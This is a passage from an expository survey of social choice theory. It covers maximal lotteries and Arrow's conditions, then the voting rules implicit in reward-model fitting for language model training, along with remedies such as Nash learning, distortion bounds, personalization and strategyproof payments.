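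Maximal lotteries meet the first condition because majority margins add up when groups merge. If no option beats a lottery on average in either group, none beats it in the merged group. Maximal lotteries also always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Young and Levenglick had proved that no rule without lotteries can do both. The conflict arose when two nine-voter committees and a third committee all elected A, but the merged group had to elect C. With maximal lotteries, only the third committee chooses A for certain. The other two choose the lottery with chances 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, so the three committees no longer agree on a result that the merged group must follow.

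In the five-voter profile, B and C are variants of each other. A beats B when C isn't running, so under composition-consistency A must also win when C runs. B's party therefore can't gain by nominating C as a worse copy of B, as it can under the Borda count. Random dictatorship also keeps A's chance the same when C enters, but it fails the second part of the condition because, if C splits into two variants, only the voters who rank one of them first affect how the variants divide their combined chance of winning.

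The theorem also needs background conditions, such as that the rule rarely returns more than one lottery. Its model uses only the share of voters with each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend the theorem to finite groups of voters. They also weaken the continuity condition, which limits how much a very small group can affect the result. They confirm that, under similar background conditions, no rule without lotteries can satisfy population-consistency together with even the first part of composition-consistency.

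The two axioms rule out other ways of using the margins. For example, cubing every margin before solving the game would raise A's chance in the nine-voter profile from 56% to 82%, but this rule satisfies only composition-consistency, not population-consistency. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible options. Brandl and Brandt show that with any finite supply of four or more, other rules can meet the axioms, though they report that every lottery such a rule chooses must be approximately maximal. They leave open whether the theorem still needs the assumption that copying the whole electorate leaves the result unchanged.

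### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Arrow had mentioned in 1951 that allowing probabilities might resolve his paradox. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) show that it can, under different requirements on preferences. The group compares every pair of lotteries, and its preferences need not be transitive, but they must be continuous and convex and satisfy a technical symmetry condition. Convexity means, for example, that if the group prefers one lottery to each of two others, it also prefers that lottery to any mixture of the two. These conditions guarantee that some available lottery is at least as good as every other, even if preferences among other lotteries form a cycle.

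People may rank the options in any way, but their preferences between lotteries must follow a fixed pattern. A person must prefer lottery p to lottery q if, when one option is drawn independently from each, p's is more likely than q's to be the one they rank higher. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C must therefore be indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. This excludes anyone who finds B almost as good as A or almost as bad as C.

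Brandl and Brandt prove that with at least four options and a rich enough range of possible preferences, any rule that treats people alike and satisfies Pareto and independence requires this restriction. With at least five options, only one such rule exists, and the lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal lotteries. If people and the group must instead maximise expected utility, these conditions are compatible only when everyone sorts the options into just two classes, good and bad, and the only possible rule is then approval voting.

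The price is that people's own preferences between lotteries can run in circles. Suppose someone ranks four options A, B, C, D and considers these lotteries:

| Lottery | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| q | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| r | 0 | 60% | 0 | 40% |

She prefers p to q, because C is better than q's result 60% of the time. She prefers q to r, because q's result is better 40% of the time and r's is better 36%. But she prefers r to p, because 60% of the time r gives her B, which is better than C. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people show this pattern, and argue that rational choice doesn't require transitivity as long as there is always a best option.

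The result satisfies both independence and fixity, Gibbard's requirement that a single social preference relation should govern every choice. But it assumes that every lottery over the available options is also available. A committee that compares A with B, eliminates the loser and then considers C still runs into Condorcet's cycle. The rule also can't help Ann and Bob, whose rankings are opposites. Every majority margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal, whether they value the compromise at 0.9 or 0.1.

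### Should chance decide?

Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing an American president by lottery would be highly controversial, and that many people would see it as a failure of democratic deliberation. People who dislike risk may prefer a guaranteed result to a lottery, especially for a decision they will make only once. Lotteries also complicate recounts, which can check the ballots but can't repeat the draw. In some Australian elections between 1918 and 1984, officials picked at random which of a winning candidate's surplus ballots to pass on to other candidates. Australia later replaced this with a method that transfers a fraction of each of the winner's ballots, so that a recount gives the same result.

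Defenders reply that chance is sometimes the only fair method. If half a group prefers A and half prefers B, any rule that always picks a winner without chance must favour one option or one person. The ancient Athenians chose many officials by lot and regarded this as a mark of democracy. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who studied maximal lotteries in 1992, wrote that "nothing could be fairer", but thought the public would have to be consulted first.

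Maximal lotteries also rarely involve chance in national elections, because these almost always have a Condorcet winner. In simulations with up to 30 options, Brandt and Seedig found that on average fewer than four had any chance of winning. Random dictatorship, by contrast, involves chance in almost every election, and an option that 99% of voters rank last still has a 1% chance of winning if the other 1% rank it first.

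But the fairness argument often supports random dictatorship better than it supports maximal lotteries. If the five voters face the same choice every week, a maximal lottery picks A every time, and the two who prefer B never get it. Drawing a ballot at random gives them B about two weeks in five, which is the kind of fairness Diamond had in mind when he defended tossing a coin between Ann and Bob.

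The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar considered a similar idea for legislatures in 1984. Each district would elect a representative by drawing one ballot at random. A party with 30% of the vote in each of 400 districts, against a single rival, would win no seats under plurality voting. With random ballots, it could expect about 120 seats and would rarely get fewer than 100 or more than 140.

A group can sometimes avoid chance by treating the probabilities as shares. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose between four budgets, three of which form a majority cycle. Instead of drawing one at random, they can blend the three in the proportions of the maximal lottery: one sixth, one sixth and two thirds. The blended budget gives 25% to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. Blending makes sense only if a mixture of two budgets is worth about as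 much as a lottery between them in the same proportions. This fails if, for example, half the money for a bridge buys nothing useful.

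## Voting rules inside language model training, 2022 to 2026

Companies that train language models also combine many people's judgments into one result, though they rarely call it voting. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed it in 2017, and in 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions.

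First, annotators compare responses. Each of them reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a function r that gives every response one score. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that somebody prefers response y to response z:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

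Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimizing the sum of

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other}))}\big)$$

over all comparisons.

Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If this step works perfectly, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where a larger β means a weaker penalty.

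Disagreement disappears in the second step. If one annotator prefers y and another prefers z, the dataset contains two contradictory records, usually with nothing to show that they reflect different values. The Bradley–Terry model treats them as if one judge with a fixed opinion had made a random error. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that loss functions like the one used to fit this model act as aggregation rules, whether or not their designers meant to choose one.

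Scores always produce a complete and transitive ranking, so a reward model meets Arrow's social ordering condition. It must therefore violate at least one of his other conditions.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

To find out which voting rule the Bradley–Terry model applies, Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case with a single prompt. For every pair of responses, the developers know the exact share of annotators who prefer one to the other, and they can give each response any score.

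Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and draw the responses for comparison at random from some fixed distribution. Define a response's Borda score as the average of P(y ≻ z) over the responses z it might face. When every response is equally likely to be drawn, this gives the same ranking as Borda's points. The loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

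At the minimum, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y. If we hold the function r fixed and replace r(y) with a number t, the left-hand side increases with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, so the reward model ranks responses by Borda score.

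Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in 1929 while working on tournaments, and Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to language model training in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which treats the differences between annotators as "hidden context" missing from the data.

Suppose the five voters are annotators and the options are three responses. Three annotators rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If we set A's reward at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.30 and C about −1.24:

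| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three shares. A has the same 60% against B and C, so B and C would need equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C. The fitted scores instead make each response's predicted shares add up to the same total as its actual shares, which is 120% for A and 140% for B. B therefore ranks above A, although 60% of the annotators prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours as the options, to argue against this way of combining preferences.

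The last step of training can enlarge the difference. Suppose the language model originally gave each response with probability one third. With β = 1, after this step it gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. With β = 10, it gives B 95% of the time and A 5%.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the response with broad acceptance, and mention the standard criticism that such a rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Like the Borda count, the method gives up Arrow's independence condition.

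### Majority labels

Developers often collect several judgments of the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. Discarding the minority's judgments, which they regard as noise, changes the voting rule. The share P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate becomes the fraction of pairwise majority votes it wins. Ranking responses by the number of these wins is *Copeland's rule*.

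In the five-annotator example, A wins two votes, B one and C none, so A now ranks first. Because these labels never conflict, developers could always make them more likely by spreading the scores further apart, so no finite scores are best. A penalty λ on large scores solves this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that each response's win rate then equals its predicted win rate plus λ times its score. This sum rises with the score, so the ranking still follows the win rates.

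Majority labels also discard the size of each majority. In the nine-voter cycle that helped show the conflict between Condorcet's principle and reinforcement, each option wins once, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, while the Borda count ranks C last.

Copeland's rule satisfies the Pareto condition. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and also beats everything that y beats, so x has more wins. The rule also accepts every profile and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it too must violate independence. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that Xiao and colleagues obtained the same rule in 2025 by changing the weights in the loss instead of the labels.

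### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda count depends on which other options are present, so it also depends on how many versions of each option there are. This matters more for language models than for elections, because annotators usually compare responses written by a language model, which may phrase the same answer in many ways.

Suppose the five annotators also see three rewordings of A, and are equally likely to prefer any of the four versions to any other. The versions of A are still in the same position against B and C, but the fitted rewards change:

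| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of A | 0 | 0.30 | −1.24 |
| Four versions of A | 0 | −0.07 | −0.77 |

A now ranks above B, although nobody's opinion has changed, because the extra versions give more weight to the comparison between A and B, which A wins. Extra versions of C would help B instead. Adding copies can also change the ranking under Copeland's rule. In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, each option has one win. Adding a slightly worse copy of C gives B and C a second win each, because both beat the copy, so they move ahead of A.

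Procaccia and colleagues call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes existing responses' rewards and gives the two similar responses almost the same reward. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting lacks this property and that a weighted version has it. The weighted version treats every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. Each response in the dataset is weighted by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The method then multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses.

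In the example, the four versions of A would share A's weight. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the rewards return to 0, 0.30 and −1.24. The repair removes the effect of the copies but still ranks B above A.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on language models' answers to a single prompt, with language models also acting as the annotators. Adding clones changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one. The test was small, and the guarantee depends on how developers measure similarity. If their measure rates two answers as similar because they share most of their words, the method will treat them as copies even when a "not" in one reverses the meaning.

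### Losing a unanimous preference

The problems described so far come from the Borda count and Copeland's rule themselves, so they would remain even with unlimited data. Generalization causes another kind of failure. Annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the reward model has to score the rest from features they share with the responses that were compared. Each response's score then depends on the scores of others, and the fitted model may no longer follow the Borda count.

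The simplest case is a linear reward model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(y) = \theta_1 x_1(y) + \theta_2 x_2(y) + \cdots + \theta_d x_d(y).$$

In practice, the features may be numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the text. Nasipuri and colleagues show how limiting this can be with three responses that have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the feature is length, and everyone ranks the medium response first, the long one second and the short one last. A linear reward must either rise or fall with length, so it can't rank the medium response first. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the short, medium and long responses rewards of 0, 0.76 and 1.51, which ranks the long response above the medium one even though everyone prefers the medium one.

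Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found that the fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference. This can happen even when each annotator's ranking exactly matches some linear reward, which guarantees that at least one linear reward respects everything the annotators agree on.

Here is a version of their example with two features, length and warmth, measured relative to a response R:

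| Response | Length | Warmth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| P′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Q′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

Two thirds of the annotators like both features and value a unit of warmth three times as much as a unit of length. They rank the responses P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R. The rest care only about brevity and rank them R′, R, Q′, Q, P′, P. Everyone prefers R′ to R because R′ is shorter and warmer, and the first group values the extra warmth more than the lost length. But the fitted weights are about 0.42 for length and 0.09 for warmth, so R′ gets a lower reward than R.

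Warmth counts for so little because the fit in effect assumed equal steps between ranked responses, as Borda did, although the annotators reported only an order. With only P, Q and R, the same two thirds prefer P to Q, Q to R, and P to R, so the best scores put Q halfway between the other two. Going from R to Q adds a unit of length and a unit of warmth, while going from Q to P adds only a unit of length, so if both steps are worth the same, warmth is worth nothing. The comparison between R′ and R does favour warmth, but the two responses are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

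Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses. (Nasipuri and colleagues point out an incorrect value in the published proof, which can be corrected.) A reward model of this kind satisfies neither the Pareto condition nor independence, but it can score responses that no annotator has seen.

### Repairs

Majority labels don't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that fitting a linear reward to them reproduces the majority ranking whenever the features allow it. Otherwise, the fitted reward has to reverse the majority on some pair. A rule that uses only the winner of each vote treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one, and Ge and colleagues prove that every such rule for fitting a linear reward sometimes reverses a unanimous preference.

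Their fix builds the ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most pairwise wins. In the example, this gives the first group's ranking, with R′ above R. The method satisfies the Pareto condition but gives up unrestricted domain, since it allows only annotator rankings that fit the features. Like Copeland's rule, it also violates independence.

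Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that making the reward model more flexible, without changing the rule, may not solve the problem. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, there is a dataset on which the best-fitting reward reverses a unanimous preference. The same is true of small neural networks with one hidden layer, if their parameters can't exceed a certain size. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result also holds for deeper networks and for the transformers behind language models. The theorems show that such datasets exist, but not how common they are.

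Unanimity is also rare among large numbers of annotators, which makes the failure seem less important. Hollender and Kraiczy answer that the "voters" might instead be a few principles, like the written ones that guide comparisons in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the failure means that a response worse on all three can get a higher reward.

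Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the data. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from one response to the other in the space of features. The arrow's direction determines which annotators approve of the change, and its length affects how much the comparison counts in the loss. In the example, P, Q and their copies differ only in response length, so many arrows point along that feature. They prove that if the arrows are equally long and spread evenly across all directions, the best linear fit respects every unanimous preference, even for pairs outside the data.

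The proof treats the reward model and each annotator as directions too. With such even data and a fixed overall size for the reward weights, each annotator's part of the loss falls as the reward's direction gets closer to hers. Suppose the reward opposes a change that every annotator wants. Turning the reward towards that change by a suitable amount brings it closer to all of them and lowers the total loss, so the original reward wasn't the best fit.

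Evenly spread directions aren't enough if the arrows differ in length. Developers can rescale the arrows to equal length, but covering all directions may require new comparisons. The method can still overrule majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy aren't sure that is a fault. If 51% of annotators want one direction and 49% another, following the majority on every pair means ignoring the 49% entirely, and a small change in numbers would reverse the whole reward.

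Nasipuri and colleagues keep the data and add a separate bonus or penalty for each response to the linear reward. They look for the smallest total adjustment that respects all unanimous preferences and every majority preference that remains after they break cycles. In the length example, a weight of 1 and a bonus of 1.001 for the medium response give the three responses rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2, which puts them in the order everyone wanted. The method accepts every profile and satisfies Pareto, so it gives up independence.

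However, a bonus for one response doesn't help score a new one. For new responses, Nasipuri and colleagues therefore drop the bonuses and choose the linear part so that it gets fewer comparisons wrong by itself. On a dataset of human judgments about machine deliberation, this linear model violated unanimous and majority preferences 16.12% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model, but it no longer satisfies the Pareto condition.

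### Cycles and richer features

A reward model can't match every majority preference if some of them form a cycle, even if it has unlimited features. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that this can happen even when there is a Condorcet winner, because the responses it beats may form a cycle among themselves. So the fact that elections almost always have a Condorcet winner is only limited reassurance for a method that has to score every response.

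Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how cycles interact with the choice of features. They measure how far a reward model's loss exceeds the loss of someone who knows exactly how many annotators prefer each response to each other one. They prove that this excess is the sum of two parts:

- *Embedding loss* arises when the features can't distinguish responses that annotators judge differently.
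- *Agreement cost* arises when no scores fit the preferences that remain visible.

Suppose three responses form Condorcet's cycle, with a two-thirds majority at each step. If the features distinguish all three, there is no embedding loss, but the cycle makes a perfect fit impossible. If the features can't distinguish the first from the third, the cycle can't be detected from them, and all of the excess is embedding loss.

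Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse, because they expose more cycles. They tested this on synthetic data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot responses. As they added features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. They found the same pattern for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

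The two parts do behave this way, but the conclusion about the total is less certain. Adding features to a reward model can't raise its lowest possible loss on the same data, because the new features can be given no weight. In the three-response example, the lowest possible excess is about 0.057 per comparison whether or not the features distinguish the first response from the third. When the total rises with more features, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect fitting or the limits that the theorem places on the rewards. Richer features don't create the disagreement behind cycles, though they may make the cycles easier to see.

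## Old remedies applied to AI training, 2023 to 2026

Theorists answered Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite by using more information than rankings, choosing by lottery, giving up a single social ordering, or charging people for their influence. Researchers have since tried all four in AI training.

### What comparisons can't show

Sen's remedy was to use more information about utilities, and annotators' choices seem to contain some. Suppose each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with utilities of her own. If she compared the same two responses many times, developers could work out how much better she finds one of them, because a weak preference leads to less consistent choices than a strong one. But they usually have one answer from each of many people:

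| Share of annotators | Preference | How often they pick A |
|---|---|---|
| One third | A by 3.23 | 96% |
| Two thirds | B by 1 | 27% |

A wins half of all comparisons, and its average utility is 0.41 higher than B's. If we swap the letters, A still wins half, but B has the higher average. No amount of such data can show which response is better for people in total. Halpern and colleagues explain that this can happen whenever the curve that turns utility differences into probabilities is not a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) draws the same conclusion about direct preference optimization.

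### How much utility training can lose

A method might still find a response nearly as good as the best. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far short it can fall. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted model could give people to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means the method can miss two thirds of the possible utility.

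They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person asked to compare x and y chooses x with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The higher η is, the more consistently people's answers follow their preferences.

Some loss is unavoidable. Let η be 5 and suppose there are many responses. About 20% of annotators value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With the right share close to 20%, every comparison splits evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes A from the others. Yet A's average utility is about 0.20, and every other response's is 0.08. A method that can only guess will almost always miss A. If we replace 0.1 with smaller and smaller numbers and adjust the shares to match, the ratio approaches

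$$k(\eta) = \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta) - 1/2},$$

which is about η/2 when η is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion for large numbers of responses if each annotator makes one comparison. With more comparisons per person, the same limit applies to any method that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability if it loses every majority vote.

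Without a penalty for changing the language model's behaviour, standard training picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most k(η) squared:

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large η, the distortion of standard training is at least about η, twice the best possible. In older work on distortion, which assumes people answer without error, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit. Inconsistent answers help because they carry some information about how much people care. But the calculation assumes that η is the same for everyone, and in real data someone who answers carelessly looks the same as someone with a weak preference.

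The penalty for changing the model's behaviour can make the loss much larger. Let η be 10 and consider three responses:

| Annotators | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose C turns up in comparisons 30,000 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which both usually lose. Because of its two enthusiasts, B wins 0.025% of these comparisons and A wins 0.022%, so the reward model ranks B above A. If the original language model almost never wrote C, and the penalty prevents it from starting to, training can only shift probability between A and B. It shifts probability towards B, even though B's average utility is 0.0002 and A's is 0.1. In examples like this one, the distortion of standard training grows exponentially with η.

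The example depends on annotators spending their time on a response that the model hardly ever writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. In a representative case, a version of standard training that caps extreme rewards has distortion roughly proportional to ηB, where B limits how much a response's frequency can differ, on a logarithmic scale, between the comparison data and the original model. If the two match, standard training is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers, so the second is best read as a correction to the more alarming part of the first. It also gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of responses that their own model writes.

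The first paper's results apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes between pairs of language models. Gölz and colleagues show that for some ways of choosing which models to pair, there is no limit to how much less useful the top-ranked model can be than another. They find this worrying because Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

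### Nash learning

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a rival method, *Nash learning from human feedback*. It replaces the reward model with one that predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Two language models play a game in which both answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The goal of training is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. For a single prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty, the result is a maximal lottery. For a real language model, developers approximate this result by training the model against earlier versions of itself.

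In the five-annotator example, three people rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Nash learning without a penalty always gives A, the Condorcet winner, whereas standard training favours B.

Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison each. The proof is short. Write ū(x) for the average utility of x. For utilities between 0 and 1, the share of people who prefer x to y satisfies

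$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar u(x) - \big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(y).$$

Let x come from the Nash-trained model and y from the best model that the penalty allows. The Nash-trained model wins at least half of these contests, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. The best model's average utility is therefore at most k(η) times the Nash-trained model's. This holds for any original model, penalty size and choice of comparison pairs, so Nash learning avoids the mismatch problem.

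It also handles majority cycles, which no reward model can reproduce. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* examines this contrast. Without cycles or ties, the majority preference is already an ordering, and scores can reproduce it.

If annotators' rankings are random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. If we divide 300 responses into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. Real opinions are not random, and surveys of voters found almost no cycles at the top, so this calculation probably exaggerates the problem.

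Nash learning has drawbacks too. As with any maximal lottery, a large minority may never get the response it prefers. Halpern and colleagues also note that adding a near-copy of a response, unlike adding an exact copy, can change the lottery, however similar the two responses are. For example, if 51% of people prefer one wording to another and the two do equally well against every other response, the lottery never picks the less popular wording.

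Researchers have fine-tuned real language models with several versions of this method. The distortion guarantee is harder to test, because nobody can observe people's utilities directly.

### Asking each annotator twice

To do better than this limit, developers need more information from each person. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) worked out how little information is enough under favourable conditions. They describe each person by the weights that person puts on features of a response, such as length and warmth. They assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size, and that developers can produce two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

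One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The method draws the questions evenly from all directions and represents each answer by an arrow of length 1 pointing towards the preferred response. If one person answered many questions, her arrows would average to a shorter arrow in the direction of her weights, and its length would be the same for everybody. Averaging one arrow from each of many people therefore gives a fixed multiple of their average weights, which determine the average utility of every response.

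This is consistent with the earlier impossibility because the assumption about size fixes how much each person's preferences count relative to another's. In the example with A and B, a third of the annotators cared more than three times as much as the rest, which the assumption excludes. Like scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, the assumption adds a comparison between people that the annotators' answers don't contain.

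A developer may also care about more than a response's average value. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but many people would prefer the first because it is more equal. Ge and colleagues show that collecting one comparison from each person can't reveal such inequality.

To see why, suppose half of one population wants longer responses and half wants shorter ones, and none of them care about warmth. In a second population, half want warmer responses, half want cooler ones, and none of them care about length. Any question that involves both features splits both populations evenly. Now ask each person two questions:

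| Question | Always wanting longer | Always wanting shorter | Always wanting warmer | Always wanting cooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer and slightly warmer? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Much longer and slightly cooler? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Everyone in the first population gives the same answer twice, while everyone in the second gives two different answers. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, even if people answer with Bradley–Terry errors. One comparison is enough if people answer it only when their preference is strong. Developers could then maximize any measure of welfare that depends on that distribution, including one that penalizes inequality.

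This requires developers to record which answers came from the same person, which they typically don't do, and to be able to write pairs of responses to specification. Other researchers have shown that asking people to choose the best of three responses can provide similar information, and that the time people take to answer provides some too. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines another difficulty. An even split may reflect lasting differences between people, or it may come from people who had no real preference but had to pick a response.

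### Several reward models

If developers know who gave which answers, they can sort annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each, instead of combining all the answers into one ordering. They can also fit a mixture of reward models to the pooled data. In the five-annotator example, no single set of scores could reproduce the shares of people who preferred each response, but a mixture reproduces them exactly by putting 60% of the weight on a model that ranks the responses A, B, C and 40% on one that ranks them B, C, A. In 2025, Halpern and three co-authors developed a method that looks for a small mixture of this kind.

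A mixture that matches the data doesn't always correspond to real groups. If annotators split evenly on every pair of three responses, the data perfectly fit a mixture where half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, but also one where half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B.

Developers must also decide what to do with several models. They can show users more than one answer, write a statement that all the groups might accept, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random for each response. Like random dictatorship, random choice preserves minority views, including extreme ones, over many conversations.

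Another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, trains one language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and tested it on language models. This rule, maximin, requires a common zero for the groups' rewards. Comparisons of responses can't determine that zero, so somebody has to choose it separately.

*Personalization* goes further and gives each user her own reward function. Few users provide enough data to train a separate model, so developers usually model each user's reward function as a weighted mix of a few shared components and estimate the weights from a handful of her choices.

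*PEBS* (2026) adjusts a reward model to individual raters but pulls each adjustment towards the population average. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings of chatbot responses, this improved the fit to new comparisons by 5.7% on average, but the median improvement was close to zero. Most of the gain came from a minority of users with unusual rating patterns.

Critics of personalization worry that it will narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and some want limits on it. Personalization also can't replace a collective choice when one decision affects many people. For example, a hospital can give a kidney to only one patient, even if citizens disagree about who should get it.

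### Annotators who misreport

The false ballot that worked against the Borda count also works in training. Suppose one of the three people who rank the responses A, B, C reports A, C, B instead. The fitted rewards of A and B become equal. With a weak penalty (β = 10 in the earlier example), the language model then gives her favourite, A, 50% of the time instead of 5%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, shows that annotators can manipulate standard training by misreporting their preferences. It also proves that, in the worst case, any fully strategy-proof method with k annotators can produce a model k times worse than the best possible one. The paper's alternative estimates each annotator's weights separately, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty, and takes the median for each feature to limit the effect of exaggeration.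 This method is only approximately strategy-proof, as we might expect given the problems with medians in more than one dimension.

Payments can also get companies to report their preferences honestly when they share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Suppose company 1 would pay $30,000 for a model that always writes formally, and company 2 would pay $10,000 for one that always writes casually. The original model does each half the time. The developer maximizes the companies' total value minus a penalty of $10,000 per unit of change to the model. The best compromise is a model that writes formally 88% of the time.

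Without payments, company 2 could claim that casual writing was worth $40,000 to it, and the model would then write formally only 27% of the time. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each company for the loss it causes the other, including any change in the penalty:

| Company 2's claim | Casual writing | True value to company 2 | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (honest) | 12% | $1,192 | $409 | $783 |
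| $40,000 | 73% | $7,311 | $16,596 | −$9,285 |

The usual proof that honest reporting is optimal applies because the penalty works like the fixed bonus for each option in Roberts's theorem. Haoran Sun and colleagues developed payments of this kind for fine-tuning in 2024. The theory assumes quasilinear utility, which is more plausible for companies than for the public. It also assumes that training finds the best compromise exactly. If training stops at a worse one, a company may gain by changing its report to steer training toward a better one.

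### Measuring a model's impact on each person

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, brought several of these remedies into one framework. Each decision z is a choice between two options, and the vector $\alpha_z$ lists how their features differ. If the model's own weights are θ, its *impact* is

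$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

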